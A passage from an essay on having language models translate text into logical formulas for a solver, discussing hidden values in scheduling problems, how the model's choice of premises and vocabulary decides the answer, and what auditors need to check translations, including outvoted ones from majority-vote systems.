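Amonkar and colleagues replaced the names, times and places in two kinds of scheduling problem with placeholders, and gave the real values only to the finished program. This reduced the amount of solving in the chain of thought by 97%, with no loss of accuracy. Warning the models against this in the prompt reduced it by only about a quarter. A model that never sees the values can't work out an answer from them and print it, but it can still misunderstand the rules. For example, it could misread "only staff may enter" as "all staff may enter" just as easily if the sentence were about Group1 and Room1.

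A model that translated the sentence about Tokyo before seeing the conclusion could not have matched its translation to the conclusion. Creswell and Shanahan's second model works under a similar restriction. The drawback of hiding the question is that a solver treats "return the documents" and "give back the documents" as unrelated unless somebody connects them, so Wang and colleagues' system deliberately aligns the wording of clause and question. A developer could translate the clauses first and add the connections afterwards as separate, labelled premises.

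### Is choosing the premises the real decision?

Defenders of these systems can argue that a checkable derivation confines the opaque part to the translation, which a person can inspect. In the archive example, an auditor can compare two short formulas with two sentences and leave the proof to a checker. If a formula matches its sentence, the auditor doesn't need to know why the model wrote it, just as a person checking a proof certificate doesn't need to know where it came from.

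This argument is strong when somebody else has supplied all the premises, but much weaker when the model has to supply some. One of Wang and colleagues' contracts allows the recipient to use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". This forbids uses not stated in the agreement only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. If the model adds that assumption, the solver can prove that such uses are forbidden; otherwise, it leaves the question open. The derivation is trivial in both cases, so the model's choice of whether to add the assumption determines the answer.

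Such gaps seem to be common in contracts. When Wang and colleagues relabelled an existing data set by strict logic, the most common change was from "follows" to "left open", in 71 cases. Inspecting the premises also takes judgement, since two annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels.

The model also chooses the vocabulary. Brunello and colleagues give three translations of "Every student passed some exam". One uses a single predicate, PassedSomeExam; another treats exams as separate objects; and the third adds grades. All three can be correct, so an auditor who compares the formula with the sentence will find no mistake, but a system that uses the first can't represent which exam a student passed. Brunello and colleagues found no work that directly evaluates this choice.

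Under the first position, an auditor checks translations, which requires a definition of each symbol, the original sentence beside each formula, and someone who can read both. Under the second, each premise should also be linked to the sentence it came from or labeled "assumption", and the auditor should be able to see whether the answer still follows without the assumptions. The second position seems clearly right for contracts and for systems like REFLEX that write all their own premises.

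An auditor would also benefit from seeing the translations that the system didn't use. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a system called LINC that translates each question several times and takes a majority vote on the result. The vote reduces the effect of random errors, but the outvoted translations are often what an auditor most needs, because they can show which reading the answer depended on. If every translation reverses "only staff may enter", the vote will be unanimous and won't expose the error, so somebody will still have to check the translation against the original sentence.
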